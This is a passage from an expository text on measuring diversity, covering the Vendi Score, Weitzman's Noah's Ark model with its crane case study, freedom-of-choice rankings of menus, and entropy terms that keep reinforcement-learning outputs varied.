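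Friedman and Dieng applied the score to image generators trained by setting two networks against each other. Some generators produced images from every category in a labelled dataset, but their images were less diverse than the originals, which a count of categories would not have revealed. The score needs no reference dataset, but this means it cannot show whether the items are good, so Friedman and Dieng recommend using it with a separate measure of quality.

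*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to other orders. It recommends orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity, because these respond to rare items. For detecting duplicates or memorized training data, it recommends infinite order. Researchers have since applied effective numbers to the outputs of language models, and *VendiRL* (2025) uses the score to help reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error, acquire varied skills.

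### Worth, order and similarity

None of these indices depends on what the types are worth. In the running example, the most diverse allocation gives nearly half the stock to C, the least valuable type. It is worth 780 points, compared with 833 for equal thirds and 1,000 for all A. If we add a worthless type that has nothing in common with the others, the most diverse allocation gives it 35 percent of the stock. The indices also depend on each type's share of the stock, not on the stock's total size. Leinster and Meckes observe that a patient who loses 90 percent of their gut bacteria may have the same diversity as before, so an index by itself gives no reason to create more of anything.

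One attempt to include worth in a diversity index is to give each species a weight $w_i$ and maximize the sum of $w_i\,p_i(1-p_i)$. This brings back the relabelling problem. With shares of one third each and the worths as weights, A contributes 2.22, but listing A as two identical halves raises its contribution to 2.78.

Ecologists measuring a community can easily avoid choosing an order by drawing the whole profile, as Leinster and Cobbold advise. But an objective has to produce one number, so its designer must pick an order or a way of combining several.

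Leinster and Cobbold expect the objection that the similarities are subjective. They answer that diversity itself is subjective, since it depends on which characteristics matter. Strains of the malaria parasite look almost identical if we compare whole genomes, but differ much more if we compare only the part that determines how the immune system recognizes them. Two communities can rank one way by genes and the other way by what the organisms do, which is a legitimate finding. This answer is convincing for ecologists, who can report both results, but less so for a planner who has to choose one allocation.

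The unit of distance also affects diversity. Leinster and Cobbold multiply distance by a constant $u$, which the user sets, so the exponential rule for similarity becomes $e^{-ud}$. If the similarities in the running example came from $u = 1$, changing to $u = 0.5$ lowers the maximum diversity from 1.86 effective types to 1.53. With $u = 10$, the maximum rises to 2.48, and C's share in the most diverse mixture falls from 49 percent to 40 percent.

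## Weitzman's diversity function and the Noah's Ark problem

The ecologists' indices depend on how common each type is. But a conservation agency often has to decide which species to preserve, and for that it needs to score sets of surviving species regardless of population size. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed such a score in *On Diversity* (1992). His diversity function gives every set of objects a number for how varied the set is, based mainly on the distances between pairs of objects.

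### The recursion

One way to score a set's diversity is to add its objects one at a time and sum each new object's distance to the nearest object already in the set. But the total can depend on the order. Suppose a rhinoceros is at distance 3 from a whale, the whale is at distance 4 from a shark, and the rhinoceros is at distance 5 from the shark. Starting with the rhinoceros, then adding the whale and then the shark, gives 3 + 4 = 7. Adding the shark before the whale gives 5 + 3 = 8.

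Weitzman takes the largest total. He defines diversity by a recursion, which computes the value of a set from the values of smaller sets:

$$V(S) = \max_{i \in S}\ \big[\,V(S \setminus i) + d(i,\, S \setminus i)\,\big]$$

Here $S \setminus i$ is the set without object $i$, and $d(i, S \setminus i)$ is the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour in what remains. A single object has a constant value $d_0$, the same for every object. For the three animals, leaving out this constant, the recursion compares three sums:

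| Animal removed | Diversity of the other two | Its distance to the nearer one | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhinoceros | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Whale | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Shark | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The diversity of the set is therefore 8 plus the constant.

Because the function takes a maximum, an object can add more to a larger set than to a smaller one. Nehring and Puppe, in their handbook chapter *Diversity*, regard this as a flaw. The rhinoceros adds 3 if only the whale exists. If the whale and the shark both exist, the rhinoceros raises diversity from 4 to 8, a gain of 4, although its nearest neighbour is still the whale at distance 3.

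### Distances that form a tree

In the running example, A and B are 0.1 apart and each is 0.9 from C. Building up the set in any order gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1. The order never matters if, among any three objects, the two largest distances are equal. Mathematicians call such distances ultrametric, and Weitzman showed that the simple rule gives a single answer only for these distances.

Ultrametric distances can be drawn as a family tree in which the lines of two types join at a height equal to their distance. The lines of A and B join at 0.1, and their common line joins C's at 0.9. If the constant $d_0$ is 1, a stem continues up to height 1. The branch lengths are 0.1 for A, 0.1 for B, 0.8 for the line A and B share, 0.9 for C and 0.1 for the stem. They add up to 2, the same value the recursion gives. Losing B removes only 0.1, because the line it shares with A remains, while losing both A and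 B removes 1.

The function depends only on which types are present, so one unit of a type adds as much to $V$ as fifty would. Suppose a planner with 100 whole units maximizes total worth plus a weight times $V$. If the weight is between about 4.4 and 10, the best plan is 99 units of A and one of C. Above 10, the best plan also includes one unit of B.

If genetic differences build up at a steady rate, the distance between two species is proportional to the time since they diverged, so the distances should fit an evolutionary tree. Real measurements never fit a tree exactly, but Weitzman proved that the recursion still generates one, whose total branch length is the diversity of the set. He interprets this tree as a maximum likelihood tree, roughly the branching history that makes the observed distances most probable.

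Computing the recursion directly means going through every subset, as in the search for the most diverse mixture. Fifteen objects have 32,767 non-empty subsets, the 19 European cattle breeds analysed in *An overview of the Weitzman approach to diversity* (Thaon d'Arnoldi, Foulley and Ollivier, 1998) have more than half a million, and 30 objects would have over a billion. If the distances are ultrametric, one pass through the objects in any order is enough.

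### Fifteen species of crane

In *What to Preserve?* (1993), Weitzman applied the function to the fifteen living species of crane. He took the distances from experiments by Carey Krajewski, who combined single strands of DNA from two species and heated the hybrid until the strands separated. The more the two species' DNA differs, the lower the temperature at which the strands separate. The distances, in hundredths of a degree, range from 7 between the Eurasian and hooded cranes to 417 between the black crowned and demoiselle cranes. They are not quite ultrametric. The sarus crane is 71 from the white-naped crane and 107 from the Siberian, but the Siberian and white-naped cranes are 190 apart. For the constant $d_0$, Weitzman used 680, the distance to the limpkin, the cranes' nearest relative outside the family.

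He also needed each species' chance of disappearing from the wild within fifty years, and used the best guesses of crane specialists. The only wild flock of whooping cranes had about 150 birds, but it had grown from 16 in 1941 and migrated between two well-protected areas. Siberian cranes numbered about 2,500, but they were declining and depended on threatened wetlands. Both species got a probability of 0.35, while the sandhill crane, which is numerous and adaptable, got 0.01.

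A computer then went through every possible combination of survivors. It multiplied the diversity of each combination by its probability, treating the species' fates as independent, and added up the results over future periods with a discount rate of 2.5 percent a year. From this total Weitzman calculated two indicators. Marginal diversity is the gain from cutting a species' extinction probability by a small fixed amount, and elasticity is the gain from cutting it by a small fixed percentage. He scaled each indicator to add up to 100 over the fifteen species:

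| Species | Extinction probability | Distance to nearest relative | Marginal diversity | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey crowned | 0.06 | 86 | 14.1 | 5.8 |
| Sandhill | 0.01 | 114 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| Siberian | 0.35 | 107 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Black crowned | 0.19 | 86 | 8.7 | 11.3 |
| Whooping | 0.35 | 29 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Red-crowned | 0.29 | 24 | 2.9 | 5.7 |

The sandhill crane is the safest crane species, yet it ranks second in marginal diversity because it has no close relatives. The whooping crane belongs to a group of five closely related species that includes the very secure Eurasian crane. If the whooping crane dies out, most of its lineage will probably survive.

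The two crowned cranes are close to each other and at least 336 from every other species. The black crowned crane is about three times as likely to disappear as the grey one, yet moving 0.01 of survival probability from the black to the grey would raise expected diversity. The chance that both survive would fall from 0.7614 to 0.7600, and the chance that both disappear would fall by the same amount, from 0.0114 to 0.0100. The change helps because having at least one crowned crane is worth about 350 units of diversity, while having a second is worth about 86.

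Weitzman contrasted this with American policy, which he thought tended to wait until a species was nearly extinct and then protect it at almost any cost. But the paradox depends on survival probability being tradable one for one. It is probably cheaper to cut a high risk by 0.01 than a low one, and if equal percentage cuts cost the same, elasticity is the right guide. The paradox then disappears, the sandhill crane falls to fourteenth place, and the Siberian crane ranks far ahead of the rest because it is both endangered and distinctive. Weitzman had no reliable cost data, so we cannot tell from the study which ranking a conservation agency should follow. The crowned cranes also look nearly symmetric partly because Krajewski had measured only a few distances for the black crowned crane and Weitzman filled in the others from averages.

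### Noah's budget

Weitzman (1998), in *The Noah's Ark Problem*, added costs to the model. He compares species to libraries and genes to books, and several libraries may hold the same book. The ark's limited capacity represents the conservation budget. Protecting species $i$ fully costs $C_i$ and raises its survival probability by $\Delta P_i$, and spending a fraction of $C_i$ gives the same fraction of the increase. Noah wants to maximize the expected diversity of the surviving species plus their expected direct utility, where $U_i$ is the value people place on species $i$ for reasons other than diversity, such as the charm of pandas or the usefulness of goats.

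Weitzman's rule is to board species in order of

$$R_i = (D_i + U_i)\,\frac{\Delta P_i}{C_i}.$$

Here $D_i$ is the distinctiveness of the species, the rate at which expected diversity rises with the species' chance of survival. The formula multiplies the value of saving the species by the gain in survival probability per dollar.

A case with two libraries shows what distinctiveness means. Each has 100 books, and 60 of the titles are the same. If the libraries survive with probabilities $P_1$ and $P_2$, the expected number of different books is

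$$W = 100P_1 + 100P_2 - 60P_1P_2.$$

The last term corrects for counting the shared books twice when both libraries survive. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) gives an example from the paper in which one species has a survival probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and Noah can raise either by 0.01 at the same cost. Here the first library's distinctiveness is 100 − 60 × 0.01 = 99.4, and the second's is 100 − 60 × 0.99 = 40.6. Noah should make the safe library safer, because the shared books will almost certainly survive there anyway and the second library can add little more than its own 40. He should help the second only if people value it for other reasons by at least 58.8 books more than the first, or if helping it costs less than about 41 percent as much.

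### Why the best policy is all-or-nothing

Weitzman proved that the best policy is "extreme", meaning that it gives some species full protection and others none, with at most one species in between. Suppose both libraries will burn down without help, and the budget is just enough to fully protect one. Fully protecting one library preserves 100 books. Spending half the budget on each gives each a survival probability of 0.5 and preserves 85 books on average, because there is a one-in-four chance that both burn.

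In general, suppose two species have partial protection. If Noah moves money from one to the other, one survival probability rises as the other falls in a fixed proportion. Expected diversity is a linear function of the two probabilities plus a term in their product. When the species overlap, the product term is negative, as in the formula for $W$, so the graph of expected diversity against the money moved curves upwards and is highest at one end. Noah can therefore move money until one of the two has full protection or none, without lowering expected diversity. Repeating this leaves at most one species with partial protection.

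The proof requires that costs be linear, that species survive independently of one another, and that each species add no more diversity to a larger set than to a smaller one. Direct utility doesn't affect the proof, because it is linear in the survival probabilities.

Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, require only that, at every point, expected diversity curves upwards in some direction. This does not guarantee that an extreme policy is best, because the budget may not allow Noah to move in that direction. Suppose the whale from the earlier example is safe, the rhinoceros and the shark will die out without help, and full protection costs 3 for the rhinoceros and 4 for the shark. Under Weitzman's original recursion, saving the rhinoceros adds 3, saving the shark adds 4, and saving both adds 8. With a budget of 3.5, spending half of it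 on each species adds 3.76 on average, while the best extreme policy adds only 3.63. Expected diversity curves upwards here if both probabilities rise together, but the budget rules that out. This example does not affect the 1998 result, because a library never adds more books to a larger collection than to a smaller one.

Rising marginal costs can also overturn the result. According to Courtois and colleagues, the marginal cost of protecting threatened Australian birds rises as the probability of extinction approaches zero. If protecting a library with probability $P$ costs $P^2$, splitting the budget evenly gives each library a 0.71 chance of survival and preserves 111 books on average, compared with 100 from protecting only one.

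All-or-nothing protection can still produce varied outcomes. If Noah can save only two of the species A, B and C, he preserves the most diversity by saving C and either A or B. Both of those pairs have a diversity of 1.9, compared with 1.1 for A and B. Under an additive objective, he would save A and B because they are worth more than C. Valuing diversity changes which species get full protection, but one species still gets none.

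The ranking formula can get this choice wrong. Suppose the direct utilities are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C, each species will die out unless Noah boards it, and the costs are equal. Before any species boards, each has a distinctiveness of 1, so the ranks are 2, 1.9 and 1.6, and Noah takes A and B, for a total of 3. Taking A and C would give 3.5. The error arises because the formula measures distinctiveness at the starting probabilities, while boarding A makes B nearly redundant. Recalculating after each boarding solves the problem here, since C then scores 1.5 and B only 1, but Weitzman wanted a list that Noah could work through in the same order whatever the budget. The list is a linear approximation to the true problem and is most reliable when each project changes survival probabilities only slightly.

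### Features instead of distances

Nehring and Puppe measure diversity by features that objects have, each with a weight. The diversity of a set is the total weight of the features that at least one member has, so a feature shared by several members counts once. Their example uses the rhinoceros, the whale and the shark. We can choose weights that reproduce the distances from earlier:

| Feature | Weight |
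|---|---|
| Being a mammal (rhinoceros and whale) | 2 |
| Living in the ocean (whale and shark) | 1 |
| Features only the rhinoceros has | 3 |
| Features only the whale has | 2 |
| Features only the shark has | 4 |

Each animal alone is worth 5. The distance between two animals is the weight of the features that one has and the other lacks, which gives 3, 4 and 5 as before. The weights add up to 12, but Weitzman's recursion gives 5 + 8 = 13. It starts with the rhinoceros and the shark and then adds the whale's distance from the rhinoceros, which is 3. That 3 includes 1 for living in the ocean, which the recursion already counted for the shark.

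Nehring and Puppe prove that the nearest-neighbour rule agrees with the sum over features exactly when the features are hierarchical. This means that for any two features, either no object has both, or every object with one also has the other. Biological classification has this structure, since every mammal is a vertebrate. Adding the feature "lives in the ocean" breaks it, because whales share that feature with fish but not with land mammals. In the running example the features are hierarchical, and their weights are the branch lengths of the tree: 0.1 for what all three types share, 0.8 for what only A and B share, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 for what is unique to each.

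Under this approach an object never adds more diversity to a set than to any of its subsets, so the rhinoceros anomaly cannot arise. However, the approach requires more judgements. Fifteen crane species have 105 pairwise distances, but 32,767 groups of them might share a feature. Restricting the features to a tree, or to intervals along a line, greatly reduces this number.

Pairwise distances are sometimes not enough to measure diversity. Nehring and Puppe describe four objects by four yes-or-no characteristics, written as 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110. Every two of them differ in exactly two characteristics, and this remains true if we replace the last object with 1001. But all four characteristics vary in the first set, while every object in the second has a 0 in the second place. The first set is more diverse if we give equal weight to features of the same kind, but any formula that uses only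 pairwise distances gives both sets the same value. This applies to Weitzman's recursion, and also to the Leinster–Cobbold diversity and the Vendi Score if similarity depends only on how many characteristics two objects share.

Phylogenetic diversity, which Daniel Faith introduced in 1992, starts from an evolutionary tree, so no one has to choose features. PRIMER-e's *Other relatedness measures* defines it as the sum of the branch lengths, which must be known in advance. Weitzman's function instead builds the tree from the distances. When the distances are ultrametric and both measures include the stem, they give the same value, which is 2 for A, B and C.

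Andrew Solow and Stephen Polasky proposed a different measure in 1994, an effective number of species. They invert the matrix of similarities between species and add up all the entries of the inverse. For two species with similarity $s$ the result is $2/(1+s)$, which is 1.05 for A and B and 1.82 for A and C. For all three types it is 1.86, which is also the greatest diversity that any mixture of them can have under Leinster and Cobbold's formula. The two agree whenever the most diverse mixture uses every type. Nehring and Puppe explain the measure as a lower bound on the diversity of a set when we know only the diversity of its members and of every pair. They doubt that it generally corresponds to a sum over features.

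A cruder rule, which also appears in work on freedom of choice, ranks sets by the distance between their two most dissimilar members. Under this rule, adding B to A and C doesn't change the set's rank, and neither would adding a hundred types that lie between them.

### Species that depend on each other

The original Noah's Ark model treats each species' survival as independent, which suits a zoo or a gene bank better than a forest. Courtois and colleagues let each species' chance of survival affect the others'. Suppose saving a predator is worth 2 and saving its prey is worth 1, with equal costs and equal direct gains from protection. If each 0.1 increase in the prey's survival probability raises the predator's by 0.05, and each 0.1 increase in the predator's lowers the prey's by 0.02, their priority scores are proportional to 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the predator and 1 + 1 = 2 for the prey, so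 the prey should come first. Here the predator comes first only if it is worth more than 2.4 times as much as the prey.

Nehring and Puppe also handle such dependence in the probabilities rather than in the diversity function. A keystone species, one on which a whole ecosystem depends, may have few distinctive features. It is valuable because its survival protects other species. Perry (2010), in *The ecological importance of species and the Noah's Ark problem*, objects that the standard economic approach is centred on humans.

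### Use in conservation

Courtois and colleagues report that some applications of Weitzman's ranking have changed how agencies allocate money, for example in New Zealand. The US Fish and Wildlife Service gives distinctiveness a smaller role. Moore, Stokes and colleagues explain in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World* that the agency gives each listed species a priority number based first on degree of threat, then on potential for recovery, and only then on taxonomic distinctiveness, which therefore only breaks ties. Under Weitzman's formula, a sufficiently distinctive species can outrank one under much greater threat.

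Actual spending is even further from the ranking by diversity alone. Moore and colleagues found that five closely related fish (Chinook, coho, sockeye and chum salmon and steelhead trout) received about two-fifths of all recorded spending on endangered species between 1993 and 2016. These fish have unusually high recreational and commercial value, so the formula could justify some of the spending through direct utility. In the 1990s, Weitzman and Andrew Metrick found that both scientific criteria and a species' appeal to people influenced American listing and spending decisions.

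## Ranking sets of options by freedom of choice

A person choosing from a menu, which economists call an opportunity set, gets only one item, whereas the species on Noah's ark all survive together. If only the final choice matters, a menu is worth as much as its best item. Under this rule, known as indirect utility, a menu of A and C is worth 10, the same as a menu of A alone. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) surveys reasons to value the larger menu more. The person's tastes may change before the choice, A may become unavailable, or the person may value having a choice for its own sake.

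### Flexibility when tastes may change

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, analysed the first reason. A person picks a menu now and one item from it later, when they know their taste. If taste $s$ has probability $p_s$ and gives item $x$ the value $u_s(x)$, the menu $M$ is worth

$$V(M) = \sum_s p_s \max_{x \in M} u_s(x).$$

Suppose two tastes are equally likely. A, B and C are worth their usual 10, 9 and 6 under the first taste, and 4, 5 and 8 under the second. Each item alone is then worth 7 on average.

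| Menu | Best under the first taste | Best under the second taste | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| A, B | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| A, C | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Adding C to a menu of A raises the menu's value four times as much as adding B does, although the formula contains no measure of similarity. B adds little because whoever dislikes A will probably dislike B too. B adds 0.5 to a menu of A but nothing to a menu of A and C. This is an example of submodularity, a property that algorithms for choosing sets use.

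Variety has only instrumental value here, as in the earlier hedge against uncertain worth. The menu's extra value comes entirely from postponing the choice. A single new item worth 9 under both tastes would be as good as A and C together.

Kreps's theorem derives a list of possible future tastes from a ranking of menus. Suppose a person ranks a finite collection of menus completely and transitively, and never ranks a menu below one of its subsets. Suppose also that if an option adds nothing to one menu, it adds nothing to any larger menu that contains the first menu. Then the person ranks menus as if uncertain about their future tastes. Different lists of tastes can explain the same ranking, but Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, made the list essentially unique by letting menus contain lotteries.

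They also allowed for people who prefer a smaller menu because it commits them to a choice, as when somebody on a diet might pick a restaurant that serves no cake. *Freedom Counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than a quarter of participants in a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert preferred to remove tempting options from their menus.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

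A person who knows their tastes perfectly may still want a choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to rank menus by freedom alone, using three axioms:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus never changes how they rank. This axiom is called independence.

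If the ranking is also transitive, the only rule that satisfies these axioms is to count the options. By the first axiom, the menus $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ tie for any two options $a$ and $b$, and by independence they still tie after we add the same further options to both. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes how much freedom a menu offers. We can turn any menu into any other of the same size by such swaps, so all menus of the same size tie. By the second axiom, $\{a, b\}$ beats $\{b\}$, and by independence it still does after we add the same further options to both. Each extra option therefore increases freedom.

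Suppose the options are ways to travel. A train alone ties with a blue car alone, so by independence the two menus still tie after we add a red car to each, even though one now has a train and a car and the other has two cars. Pattanaik and Xu treated the theorem as a kind of impossibility result. They called counting a "naive principle" and concluded that independence should be dropped, because what an option adds should depend on what the menu already contains.

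Independence is separability applied to menus. The first axiom removes any difference in quality between options. Without it, we could rank menus by the summed worth of their items, which satisfies the other two axioms and puts A and B (19) above A and C (16). Changing only the first axiom, so that quality counts, would therefore bring back an additive objective. Counting options also has the relabelling problem, since it ranks a dealer who offers one car in a hundred shades above a town with a car, a train and a bicycle.

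### Sen's objection and essential options

Amartya Sen instead blamed the framework for ignoring preferences. He argued that how much freedom a menu offers depends partly on what the person wants. But a person's actual preferences seem too narrow a basis, since a ban on a religion restricts a person's freedom even if they would never have joined it. Peter Jones and Robert Sugden proposed considering all the preferences a reasonable person might have.

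This proposal also leads to a contradiction, which Barberà and colleagues describe. Suppose every reasonable person prefers a good hospital to a bad one. Adding the good hospital to a menu with only the bad one seems to increase freedom, while adding the bad hospital to a menu with only the good one seems to add none. If the two single-hospital menus also offer equal freedom, the menu of both must offer more freedom than the good hospital alone, and also the same amount. Sugden thought the mistake was assuming that adding the good hospital increases freedom. If the value of choosing lies in exercising judgement, an obviously superior option can reduce that value by leaving nothing to think about.

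Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, also holds that an option adds no intrinsic value if every rational person must rank it below the existing ones. This is one of five conditions he uses to challenge the idea that freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake.

Clemens Puppe started from a ranking of menus instead of a list of preferences. An option is essential in a menu if removing it reduces the freedom the menu offers. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, compares two menus by pooling their options, finding which are essential in the pool, and counting how many of those each menu contains. If an option is essential when it is best under some taste, then in the earlier example A and C are essential in the pool of all three types, and B is not. The menu of A and C therefore ranks above the menu of A and B, because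 it has two essential options and the other has one. If every option is essential in every menu, the rule simply counts the options in each menu.

The comparisons can be circular. Suppose there are three slow cars, two trains and one excellent car. Every reasonable person prefers the excellent car to the slow ones, but apart from that, any vehicle could be some reasonable person's favorite. The slow cars then rank above the trains by three to two, the trains rank above the excellent car by two to one, and the excellent car ranks above the slow cars by one to zero. Puppe and Xu found that their rule is transitive only under very restrictive conditions. The rule also ignores similarity, so if one reasonable person wants a red car and another wants a blue one, two cars again tie with a car and a train.

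The choice of preferences connects counting to Kreps's model. *Notes on Effective Freedom* gives one menu more freedom than another if, under every preference in some collection, it contains something better than everything in the other. Depending on the collection, this can give either indirect utility or counting. Kreps's formula has the same two extremes. With only one possible taste, a menu is worth its best item. Now suppose all six orderings of A, B and C are equally likely, and the best item is worth 3 points, the next 2 and the last 1. Any menu with one item is then worth 2, any menu with two is worth 2.67, and the full menu is worth 3. So someone who values flexibility but knows nothing about future tastes, not even that people who like A tend to like B, would rank menus by counting their items.

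### Groups of similar options

In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu ranked menus without using preferences, but added a judgement about which pairs of options are similar. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) explain the ranking in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*. It divides each menu into as few groups as possible, so that any two options in a group are similar, and ranks menus by their number of groups. A menu of two cars has one group, and a menu of a car and a train has two.

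The axiom that replaces independence applies only when an added option creates a new group. A train alone still ties with a blue car alone. Adding a red car to the train creates a second group, so the axiom implies that the train and red car offer at least as much diversity as the two cars. It does not imply the reverse, because adding the red car to the blue car creates no new group.

Because resemblance is not transitive, there may be several ways to form the smallest number of groups. Suppose orange paint is similar to both red and yellow, but red and yellow are not similar. A menu of all three has two groups, and orange can go in either. Adding yellow to a menu of only orange leaves the number of groups at one, but adding it to a menu of red and orange raises the number from one to two. No list of tastes in Kreps's model produces that pattern, so this kind of diversity is not the same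 as flexibility.

van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, points out another weakness. With only two levels of similarity, a blue train and a red bus count as exactly as diverse as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

### Rankings based on distance

Distances between options can represent degrees of dissimilarity. Eckehard Rosenbaum used the crude rule mentioned earlier, which ranks sets only by the distance between their two most dissimilar options, and Marlies Ahlert proposed a similar ranking. Under both rankings, a country that permits only the most extreme left-wing and right-wing opinions has as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything in between. Ahlert accepted this, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on the extremes. Van Hees replies that many Western countries, which allow everything except the far right, would then have less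 freedom of speech than a country that allows only the two extremes.

*The Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2001) proposes a procedure that starts by listing each option's distances to the others from smallest to largest. The option with the smallest first entry is removed, with later entries breaking ties, and its distance to its nearest neighbour is recorded. This is repeated with the remaining options until one is left, and the recorded distances are then added up. For example, suppose the whale is at distances 3 and 4 from the rhinoceros and the shark, which are 5 apart. The whale is removed first and contributes 3, and the remaining pair contributes 5. The total is 8, which is also what Weitzman's recursion gives without its constant.

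Bossert and colleagues derive this ranking from axioms. One ranks menus of two options by the distance between the options. Another is a weak form of independence, which applies only if the added options are at the same distance from their menus and each would be the first option the procedure removes. They present the ranking as a measure of diversity, not desirability, since a political coalition, for example, may gain strength from a new member who agrees with the rest.

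They also offer a proof that the procedure always gives the same total as Weitzman's function. It does for three options and for distances that fit a tree, but the claim fails for some sets of four. Take four options with these distances:

| | $w$ | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| $x$ | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| $y$ | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $z$ | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The closest pair is $w$ and $x$. The procedure removes $w$, because its next distance is 3 and that of $x$ is 4. The remaining three are all 4 apart, so the total is 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. Weitzman's recursion can instead remove $x$, which also contributes 2 but leaves three options with a diversity of 9, for a total of 11. The proof assumes that it is always better to discard whichever of the two closest options is nearer to the rest. Here $w$ is near $y$ but far from $z$, so keeping it preserves more diversity. The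 axioms therefore justify the procedure, but they justify Weitzman's function only where the two agree.

### Van Hees's impossibility results

Van Hees asked whether Pattanaik and Xu's approach could still work if its independence axiom took distance into account. Under his revised axiom, if two menus tie and the same option is added to both, the menu farther from that option ranks higher. If one menu already ranks higher, it still does afterwards if the new option is at least as far from it as from the other. Applying this axiom requires a distance from an option to a whole menu, and the obvious choice is the distance to the menu's nearest member.

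That choice leads to a contradiction when four options are evenly spaced in a row, such as holidays in Greece of one, two, three and four weeks. Menus with a single holiday tie, so {1} ties with {4}. If we add the three-week holiday to both, {1, 3} ranks above {3, 4}, because three weeks is further from one week than from four. The two-week holiday is one week from the nearest option in each of these menus, so adding it keeps the order, and {1, 2, 3} ranks above {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first, {2, 4} ranks above {1, 2}, and after we add the three-week holiday, {2, 3, 4} ranks above {1, 2, 3}.

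Using the distance to the furthest member fails in the same way. A weighted mix of the nearest and furthest distances also fails, given five evenly spaced options and a somewhat stronger axiom. Van Hees argues that these measures fail because they consider only one or two members of the menu.

If we use the sum of the distances to all members, a consistent ranking exists, but a near-duplicate can add more freedom than a clearly different option. Suppose the menu has holidays of 7 and 21 days. A 14-day holiday is 7 days from each, for a sum of 14. A 6-day holiday is 1 day from one and 15 from the other, for a sum of 16, so it would add more freedom. Van Hees requires that a near-copy never add more than an option clearly different from everything on the menu, and shows that no ranking can meet this requirement and also follow the sum or the average.

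As van Hees stresses, these results do not rule out every ranking that combines freedom with diversity. Bossert and colleagues avoid them because their weaker independence axiom does not allow the steps in the holiday argument. The two-week holiday would be the first option removed from {1, 2, 3} but not from {2, 3, 4}, so the axiom does not apply, and the procedure ranks the two menus equally. Nehring and Puppe avoid them by starting from features instead of distances. Some philosophers would not want such a combination. Ian Carter, for example, denies that the diversity of a person's options affects how free they are.

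### Varied menus and varied outcomes

All these rankings value variety for the person choosing, not for the world that results. Suppose a hundred people each have a menu of A and C, each option is made only if someone picks it, and all of them pick A. The outcome is uniform and C never exists, yet each person had as much freedom as if half of them had picked C. Conversely, a planner who assigned different lives to different people could create a varied world in which nobody had any choice.

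Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people value freedom of choice for its own sake. They asked 4,902 participants in ten countries to compare fifteen pairs of menus for choosing a hospital, and to say which menu offered more freedom, which had the best option and which was better overall. A participant counted as valuing freedom this way if they preferred a menu that offered more freedom but whose best option was no better than the other menu's. More than 80 percent did so at least once, and participants did so in 48 percent of the relevant cases. Most participants' judgments of freedom fitted rules based on menu size. Their judgments of which menu was better overall more often fitted rules based on the quality of the options, though answers varied a good deal.

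This gives some support to Pattanaik and Xu's rule as a description of how people use the word "freedom". But the study's size-based rules include one that counts only dissimilar options, so people may prefer larger menus without counting a second car as much as a train. The answers also concern hypothetical choices and don't show how much quality people would give up for a longer menu.

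## Entropy terms and the loss of variety in reinforcement learning

A language model gives some probability to an enormous number of answers, yet after training it may give nearly the same answer every time, much as a hundred people can all pick A from a menu of A and C. Engineers often counter this by adding an entropy term to the objective, so that the system scores higher when its outputs vary. The same term also follows from a model of crop disease in which nobody values variety for its own sake.

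### Temperature and the exponential solution

Let $a_i$ be the worth per unit of type $i$ and $p_i$ its share of the stock. The objective adds the entropy of the shares to the average worth:

$$V = \sum_i a_i p_i + T\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

The weight $T$ is the temperature, the number of points of average worth that the planner would give up for one more unit of entropy. Entropy is concave, so the rule of equal marginal values gives the best allocation. A larger share for type $i$ adds value at the rate $a_i - T(\log p_i + 1)$. If we set this rate to the same number for every type and solve for the share, we get

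$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{a_j/T}}.$$

| Temperature | A | B | C | Plain sum of worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 0.03 | 988 |
| 1 | 72 | 27 | 1 | 968 |
| 2 | 57 | 35 | 8 | 934 |
| 10 | 39 | 35 | 26 | 861 |
| Infinite | 33 | 33 | 33 | 833 |

At any positive temperature, every type gets some share, as under the logarithmic rule. The formula doesn't account for similarity between types, so at a temperature of 1 nearly all the variety comes from B, which is almost a copy of A.

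The exponential formula depends only on differences in worth, so adding 100 points to the worth of every type leaves the shares unchanged. Doubling every worth has the same effect as halving the temperature, which means the formula needs a meaningful unit of worth. Under the logarithmic rule, which gave (40, 36, 24), doubling every worth changes nothing, but adding 100 points to each brings the shares close to a third each. That rule therefore needs a meaningful zero.

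The formula uses average worth. Total worth grows with the stock, but the entropy of the shares does not. If a planner adds the entropy to total worth instead, a temperature of 1 with 100 units has the same effect as a temperature of 0.01 in the formula, and practically everything goes to A.

Any other allocation $p$ falls short of the best one, $p^*$, by

$$T \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{p^*_i}.$$

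The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another, which is zero only when the two lists are the same. Maximizing worth plus entropy is therefore equivalent to matching a target distribution as closely as possible. Several of the remedies for lost variety differ only in the target or in how they measure the mismatch.

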